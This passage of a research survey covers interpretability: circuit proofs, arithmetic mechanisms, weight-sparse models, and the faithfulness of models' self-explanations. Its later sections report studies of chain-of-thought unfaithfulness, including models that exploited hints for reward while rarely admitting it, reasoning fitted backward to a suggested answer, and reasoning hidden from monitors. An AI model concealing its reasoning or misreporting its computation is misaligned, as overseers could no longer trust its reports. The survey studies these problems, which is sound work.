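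Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles of five items. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the 100, and the researchers then found specific ways that many of these networks departed from it. The coset explanation is partly true, but it guaranteed nothing for any network. A short proof with a strong guarantee is therefore good evidence that a network is clean and that researchers understand it, but a failed proof does not show that the network is messy.

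Nobody has yet obtained a useful guarantee of this kind for a whole language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tried to derive one automatically for a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The paper used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single set of latents. The guarantee was worthless for the full model, though not within a single MLP layer. A major source of error was that several latents usually feed into the same neuron, and the neuron's nonlinear function makes their joint effect hard to predict from their separate effects.

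Much of this mixing of latents came from the tool. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest latent supplied on average 30 per cent of a neuron's total input from latents. Penalising mixing during training raised this share to 60 per cent and barely reduced reconstruction accuracy. In one layer, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron then preserved 63 per cent of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. The crosscoder still reproduced the last layer poorly, so a large part of the model's computation remained unexplained.

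### Rules of thumb for arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and they may do it less neatly than a network trained only to add. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used ablation to find which components of four models mattered for prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In one of them, Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operation to the final position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each of the later MLP blocks, or 1.5 per cent of the block's neurons, were enough for correct answers.

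The researchers then plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron fires for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range, which include the correct answer, 158, and many wrong ones. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as one of the two numbers falling in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics", whose small contributions add up to the right answer.

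Suppose, for example, that some neurons favour results from 150 to 180, others favour results from 140 to 165, and a third group favours results that end in 8. Each rule allows several answers, but only 158 satisfies all three.

An automatic test matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. The match could be loose, because a neuron passed if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those the rule described. The researchers also chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons, and used only problems that the model answered correctly. The result is good evidence that most of the important neurons follow recognisable numerical patterns, but weaker evidence that the patterns are unrelated to one another.

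### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in three mid-sized language models. The models represent numbers on a generalised helix, a shape that combines a steady rise with movement around circles. Interventions showed that the helix strongly affects addition and subtraction, and also affects multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, using the Clock algorithm. They fitted helices to the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks, and to the inputs of individual neurons.

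The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues measured which problems activate a neuron and which answers it makes more likely, while Kantamneni and Tegmark measured the form in which the models hold the numbers. A neuron that responds to the steady rise of a helix will activate for a range of numbers. If one of the circles repeats every ten numbers, a neuron that responds to that circle will activate for a particular last digit. At least some of the rules of thumb could therefore be single neurons' parts in a calculation on a helix.

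The modular addition networks support this reading. McCracken and colleagues also describe neurons that each favour a set of possible answers, but one formula and a handful of frequencies generate all the sets. Someone who knew the formula could predict most of what a neuron does from its frequency and the position of its peak. In a true bag of heuristics, knowing some rules would not help predict the others, so the explanation would grow with every neuron.

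The studies disagree about how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues think the wave-like features found in earlier work are only part of a more complex mechanism. The Clock proposal also needs some caution, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that small networks once thought to use the Clock do not. To settle the matter, researchers could fit the helix formula to the important neurons on some numbers and test its predictions on others. If the formula also predicted which sums a model gets wrong, that would be strong evidence for a single algorithm.

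Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses its addition neurons for months as well as ordinary sums, which shows that these neurons are not tied to one kind of question. But a collection of rules could also be reused if each question reduces to the same sum.

### Good predictions without the underlying law

A network can also predict well without learning the law behind its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests for this without inspecting neurons. Researchers choose a theory of how the data arise, such as Newtonian mechanics for planetary orbits. They train the model further on many small artificial datasets consistent with the theory, and examine how it fills in the cases each dataset leaves out. A model that has learned Newton's laws should tend to fill them in according to those laws, but models that predicted orbits very well did not.

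This result is evidence against the idea that a network must find the deepest regularity in its data to predict accurately, but it does not show that the network's computation is messy. Kepler described planetary orbits with a few simple laws before Newton's theory of gravity, and a network could also have a clean method that does not involve forces. The model may also represent something that the further training does not use. Still, the result gives researchers reason to doubt that they will find a particular algorithm just because a physicist would use it.

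### Two networks that draw the same image

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues more generally that ordinary training produces disorder, a claim it calls the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network splits what should be one function into separate, redundant pieces. For example, a network that draws a symmetrical face might compute the left and right halves separately. A representation is entangled if functions that should be independent interfere with each other, so changing the mouth might also distort the background.

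The evidence comes from pairs of tiny networks that produce the same image. One network in each pair evolved through an open-ended process, and the other was trained to produce the image by gradient descent, the standard method. The networks calculate the brightness or colour at each point of an image, so researchers can display each neuron's output as an image too. The evolved networks were orderly inside, with parts that corresponded to meaningful aspects of the picture, while the trained networks were fractured and entangled.

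The comparison proves that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internal structures, so good performance does not guarantee a clean network. It is much weaker evidence about language models. A network trained on one image gains nothing from reusable parts, because it never has to handle a second image. The evolved networks also reached their image through a series of earlier ones, instead of having it as a fixed target from the start. The difference in structure may therefore come from the sequence of tasks as much as from gradient descent.

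The modular addition network is a counterexample to the strongest version of the hypothesis, because it learned by gradient descent and still became orderly. It had a simple rule to learn, weight decay favoured an efficient solution, and training continued long after the network had memorised its examples. Language models train on far more varied data, and much of what they learn, such as the names of capital cities, follows no short rule. Even with ideal training, they would probably need to store a very large number of separate facts as well as some general algorithms.

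## Can networks be trained to be easier to interpret?

The network that learned modular addition became orderly partly because its training included weight decay, so training partly determines how readable a network is. Researchers can therefore investigate why they failed to interpret a network by changing its training and applying the same tools again. If the tools now work better, the earlier failure came at least partly from the model and was not inevitable. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is one example. The new network must also perform about as well as the old one, because a network that does less is usually easier to explain.

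### An activation function that favours single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinear function in the MLP block. The usual function acts on each neuron separately, but the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x lists the inputs to all the neurons, and softmax divides a total of 1 among them, giving much larger shares to larger inputs. Multiplying each input by its share barely changes (4, 0, 0, 0), because the first neuron gets nearly all of the total, but it shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that occupies one neuron therefore keeps its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons becomes weak.

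SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size. Evaluators then spent a minute or two on each of 600 neurons without knowing which kind of model it came from. In models with up to 40 layers, they found a plausible explanation for about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons and 35 per cent of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were closer, at 42 and 33 per cent.

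LayerNorm may also have brought back the problem that SoLU was meant to remove. It can enlarge a weak, spread-out feature so that later layers can still use it. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models were "smuggling" superposition through small activations, which would make some features clearer while hiding others. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This check was informal, but the evaluators would have missed the problem because they had looked only at strong activations. In a later note, the researchers said they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strong activations alone.

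### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from every entry of the residual stream. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025, appeared at ICML 2026), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models with very few connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the idea as training a network with many more neurons, but connecting each to only a few dozen others.

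The researchers trained the models to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited activations to about 1 nonzero value in 4.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. To find the circuit for a task, they trained an on–off switch for every node. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one entry of the stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value. They trained the switches to leave on as few nodes as possible while the model still did the task well. The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the circuit's edges.

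### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with one, and the same is true of double marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron acts as a detector and is positive for either kind of opening mark. Another acts as a classifier and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector to decide where to attend, and copies the classifier's value to the end of the string:

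output = Σ aⱼcⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(s × dⱼ) / Σ exp(s × dᵢ)

Here dⱼ and cⱼ are the detector's and classifier's values at token j, and s sets how sharply the head focuses. In a simplified case, s is 5, the detector is 1 at the opening mark, and both neurons are 0 at the 50 other tokens. The mark then gets 148/(148 + 50), or 75 per cent, of the attention. The output is 0.75 after a double mark and −0.75 after a single one, and its sign determines the closing mark.

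The circuit still works when the researchers replace the rest of the model's activations with their averages, and the model does the task badly without the circuit. The two neurons and two attention channels at its centre have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope researchers could trace such a circuit without first choosing a task.

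Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average passes a threshold. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The whole model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's score on its own task, because the researchers used the explanation to predict an error in the whole model, not just in the isolated circuit.

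### What the smaller circuits cost

The researchers found that a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, making the model larger made circuits smaller and predictions better, because more connections were available during training and each neuron ended up with fewer. Capability and interpretability therefore conflict at a given model size, but a larger model can have more of both.

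So far this has worked only in small models. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao, posting as leogao (2025), thinks the method is unlikely ever to produce the most capable models directly. The aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

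Even in the sparse models, circuits for harder tasks have some concepts that are spread over several nodes, which also have other functions. The models may be too narrow to separate the concepts, or a little superposition may be useful to any network.

### Are the small circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the pruning could also find circuits for tasks the model does not perform. For a nonsense task, in which "is" should follow a sentence with a male name and "when" a sentence with a female one, it found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", required about 10 nodes.

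Some nodes also changed roles. One indicated the gender of the first name in the pruned model but not in the original. In another test, the right pronoun matched the gender of the first of two names. The names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The original model wasn't relying on this shortcut, since it gave the right pronoun 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender, but many pruning runs produced circuits that used only the shortcut.

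LayerNorm is part of the problem. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and LayerNorm scales up what is left, so a few nodes can have far more influence than they normally do. When Drori prevented this, the circuits became much larger. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may give more faithful but larger circuits. Drori blames the pruning method, which can mislead researchers even when a network was trained to be interpretable, and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

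Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits altogether. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored by the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

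A good rule has a recovery of at least 0.75, while restoring the weight everywhere else repairs at most a quarter of the damage. The rule may cover at most half of all tokens, and it must keep working on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 0.4% |

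Drori's two models have the same architecture and training text, so the difference between them comes from the sparse training, not the tool. But the test favors sparse models. A dense model spreads its computation over far more weights, and its neurons or directions could be orderly even if hardly any single weight has a function we can describe. Most weights in the sparse models have no reliable rule either.

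### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Researchers can also leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons fire. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP block had 8,192 neurons, but only 8 were active on any token. To test interpretability, a language model used automated descriptions of neurons to predict whether they fired on new passages, a task where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time for the sparse model, compared with 61 per cent for a dense model with the same loss and 67 per cent for a dense model of the same width.

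The price was width, since the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss. Across 35 models, the loss roughly followed

L = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the number of neurons relative to the width of the stream and K is the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 requires a model only about 2.3 times as wide. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for models that have to learn more than children's stories.

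The model could also be used to test SAEs, because its neurons are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of one MLP block, which is the kind of sparse sum SAEs are designed to find, and gave it the correct number of latents and of active latents. The SAE still failed, with an average similarity of only 0.47 between a neuron's output vector and the closest latent. A transcoder reached 0.71.

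Mixture-of-experts models, which large developers already use to save computing power, are sparse in a similar way. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) probed single neurons and found less polysemanticity in these models than in dense ones, although some of the neurons' selectivity comes from how the router sorts tokens. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found the same tendency when comparing toy models with similar loss, and argues that capability and interpretability don't have to conflict.

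In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) shrank each expert to a single neuron and removed its nonlinear function. Once the router has chosen a few neurons, the block only multiplies the stream by a simple matrix, which is much easier to analyse. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, this design predicted text better than standard ones for the same amount of computation, making it the most promising of these designs on efficiency. However, it has the least evidence of interpretability. That evidence comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories, in which, for example, different characters' names activated similar sets of neurons.

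### Was the dense model tangled?

A sparse model and a dense one may reach the same loss by different methods, just as networks learned different ways to add. A clear circuit in the sparse model would then reveal little about the dense one. Dense models also made the bracket error, which is some evidence that their methods are similar. But different methods can share a weakness, and many ways of counting brackets would work less well on long lists.

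Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before every attention step and MLP block. Training rewarded accurate translations and also required the dense model's predictions to be matched by mixed runs, which pass partly through one model and partly through the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to a single one and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar change to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that the dense model represents the same properties, but not that it processes them with the same circuit.

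Korznikov and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause of polysemantic neurons, which combine unrelated signals. They trained a dense MLP block with 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse one with 8,192. The dense block reproduced the sparse block's outputs with an error of about 8 per cent, but its neurons were polysemantic, each drawing most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One combined signals for body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. Because the original neurons were known and interpretable, this mixing was in the dense block and was not produced by the tool used to study it. The experiment shows that compression can make an interpretable computation hard to interpret, but not that ordinary training starts with an interpretable computation and compresses it.

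Removing weights after training does not seem to make a network's circuits simpler. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from an image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. The remaining weights fell into more separate groups, but the circuits for recognising particular classes still used 15 to 16 per cent of the nodes, slightly more than before. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights from the start can organise a computation differently, whereas pruning only removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same classifier with sparse weights from scratch.

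Some of the apparent tangle also depends on how researchers describe the dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, left the trained model's behaviour nearly unchanged but rewrote a weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each unit between A and B reads from a few entries and writes to a few others. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, circuits made of these units needed fewer connections than circuits made of transcoder latents to perform equally well. An exact rewriting into dense matrices did not have the same advantage, so the sparse connections contributed to it.

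Arora and colleagues had already found that circuits in ordinary dense models need no more neurons than SAE latents. Gao and colleagues' 16-fold difference is in the number of connections. Dense training may therefore tangle the connections between neurons more than the neurons themselves. Yan and colleagues' work suggests that a better description can remove part of that tangle without changing the training.

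## Why do models' explanations of themselves differ from what they compute?

The explanations discussed so far come from researchers and their tools. A language model can also explain itself, either when someone asks how it reached an answer or in the reasoning it writes before answering. These self-explanations can be unfaithful too, but a better tool can't correct them the way it can correct a misleading saliency map. The saliency map's error is in the tool, while a false self-description is part of the network's output.

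### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic researchers used an attribution graph, which traces the computation on a single prompt, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one for the sum's approximate size and one for its last digit. In the first, a latent for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another for a sum near 92. In the second, a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates another for a sum ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

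Neither path gives the answer alone, but a rough range and a last digit can together determine it, as in the example of 226 − 68. This method never carries a 1, because the rough path already supplies the tens.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same latents as before.

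Attribution graphs are incomplete, so the model may do some carrying that this one missed. The evidence for the last-digit path is stronger. Its latent for numbers ending in 6 and 9 also fired on text that wasn't written as a sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. There it helped the model predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a latent for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

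The model's account of itself was therefore false, but the method it actually used was orderly, and researchers could read it. Goodfire has described another readable method that isn't taught at school, in which a model computes several remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, it separately finds that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 10. A false self-report is a fact about the model, but it gives no reason to think that the underlying computation is disorderly.

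### Why training doesn't link the two

A language model first learns by predicting text. Training on text that contains sums favors any weights that produce the right totals, regardless of method. It also favors weights that reproduce people's explanations of addition, which mention carrying. The loss does not compare the model's explanation with the activations that produced its sum. The people who wrote the training text were also describing their own methods, not a transformer's.

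Later training does not necessarily make a model's explanations match what it computes. When developers reward a model for correct final answers, any reasoning that leads to a correct answer earns the same reward, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. Many developers also use reward models, networks that score responses by how good people would find them, and a tidy justification may score well. Chua and Evans (2025) report some evidence in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reward models make responses less faithful.

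### Tests with planted hints

Researchers can't trace every answer through a network, so they usually test written reasoning, or chain of thought, by adding a cue to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that such cues systematically changed models' answers, but that the written reasoning didn't mention them.

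In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were a person's suggestion, while others were in the question's metadata or involved the grading. The score is

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning admits the hint's influence / all answers changed by the hint

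Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, asking each question once without a hint and once with each type.

| Test | Model | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 | 39.7% |
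| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 | 89.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears twice with quite different rates, so the rates depend partly on the test. They also depend on how the answers are judged. Young cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But models also differed widely within Young's test, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Much of the unfaithfulness is therefore a feature of the models.

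Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. The evidence for this is weak, because counting keywords doesn't separate mentions of a hint from admissions that it mattered, and a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning. More worryingly, the 2025 study found that models that had learned in training to exploit hints for rewards mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

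Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not perfectly so.

These tests show that the text leaves something out, but they don't show what the model did instead. The Anthropic researchers looked inside one such case by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23423, a cosine it can't calculate directly, and telling it that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then wrote down as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the reasoning changed to reach that answer.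 On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the written step matched the graph. The same model can write faithful reasoning for one problem and unfaithful reasoning for another, and in the unfaithful case, too, the graph made the hidden method clear.

### Concepts that don't reach the page

Gurnee and colleagues studied what Claude models represent but don't write, using the J-lens, a tool that reads out concepts in a network's middle layers as words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" without writing "spider", but the J-lens shows that word. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps made the expected new answer the model's top answer in 70 per cent of trials.

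The concepts that the lens can read account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues compare these concepts to a workspace that many parts of the network can read from. They found that a model's reports about itself depend heavily on these concepts.

In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the readable direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model's answers and its continuation relied on different representations of the passage's language, so the answers could be wrong while the continuation was right. Because the researchers created this mismatch, the experiment shows how a false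 self-report can arise but not how often it does.

A second experiment examined the character counts that help a model place line breaks. While the model continued a passage, it broke the lines in the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long the lines were, the model gave the right count, and the lens showed numbers. Information that a model uses automatically can thus become available for it to report when a question requires it.

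On the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. A model could plausibly report these intermediate results correctly without being able to report how it computed them. Lower-level parallel paths produce a sum such as 21, and a model might have no words for those paths at all.

Some unwritten concepts matter for safety. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results and left them out of its reply without explanation. The lens showed "fake" and "injection" (a prompt injection is text planted to manipulate a model). In another test, the researchers began Sonnet 4.5's answer with whichever of two options it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet the model argued for the option in 88 per cent of cases. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens can read all strategic reasoning, since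 a well-practised behaviour might bypass the workspace.

### Tests of introspection

A model that describes its own state correctly might only be repeating claims about language models from its training data. To count as introspection, a report should depend on the state it describes. Researchers can test this by changing the state and checking whether the report changes too.

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that a thought might have been implanted in its activations. They also wrote the start of its reply, in which it claimed to have detected one. With nothing implanted, the model was most likely to name an elephant. They then added the direction for another concept, such as lightning, while the model read the question. The model named that concept in most trials, and the added direction didn't make it write "lightning" anywhere else in the reply.

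They also split each concept's direction into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance but produced almost as many correct reports as the lens's own direction for the concept. The rest produced few, even at several times the strength. Disabling the 1 per cent of middle-layer attention heads that best relay readable concepts cut the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling the same number of random heads didn't lower it.

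This is good evidence that some self-reports depend on internal states. But the researchers supplied the model's claim that it had detected something, so the test measures whether the model can identify an implanted concept, not whether it would notice one unprompted. The elephant example shows the difference, because the model named a thought even when nobody had implanted one.

Other results are harder to interpret. When told not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying a sentence, the model represented the bridge anyway, and the readout also contained "damn". Across 40 concepts, "damn" appeared in 82 per cent of such trials, up from 30 per cent before the model was trained as an assistant. The word could be a reaction to failing, but Gurnee and colleagues haven't shown that failing causes it. They also found that suppressing the workspace made models describe experience in flat,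 mechanical language, whether the experience was their own or other people's. The workspace may therefore support writing about experience in general more than it gives the model access to its own.

Training can connect what a model would say to what it computes. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for reflection. On later tasks without interruptions, its score on a dishonesty test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The score rose back to 0.22 when they removed the directions for the ethical concepts that training had added. The training brought the model's behaviour closer to its words, but the study did not test whether the model described its own computation more accurately.

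### When the written steps do the work

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it produces a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result at the first layer and continue from there. The written steps are therefore part of the computation when a problem is long enough. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) attributes to Korbak and colleagues the view that written reasoning may be unfaithful in simple cases, but that complex problems often require models to write their reasoning out.

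The hint tests have a serious limitation because a hint makes a question easy. The model can adopt the suggested answer in one step and doesn't have to write that step down. Low acknowledgement rates on such questions may therefore be weak evidence about the model's reasoning on problems it can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

Two experiments support the reply. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the workspace while Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems. Its performance fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps stored what the workspace otherwise would have. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) gave a weaker model the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning on problems the weaker one had failed. As little as 20 per cent of the text significantly improved its results, so the text contained real steps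 that another model could use.

But people may not be able to read the reasoning steps a model needs. Baherwani and colleagues cite work that used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason in abstract symbols people can't interpret. They also cite evidence that a model's final answer can sometimes be read from its activations long before the written reasoning reveals it. In those cases, the rest of the text partly just gives the appearance of working out an answer the model has already reached.

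### Recent models need fewer written steps

The argument from necessity applies to fewer problems as models improve. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. A model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Without writing out the steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of these two-step questions right, and 34 per cent of three-step ones.

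The issue became a public dispute in September 2026 over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improves the model's performance also makes less of its thinking visible. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that Astra works out elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones. If so, its text could still be a useful guide to an argument's main points while omitting the steps that connect them.

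In November, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without writing if they predict text better or have certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but they expect written reasoning to become less reliable for monitoring models as they become more capable.

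A step the model doesn't write down may still be readable inside the network, as "spider" was, and better tools, such as Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ lens, can reveal more of these steps.
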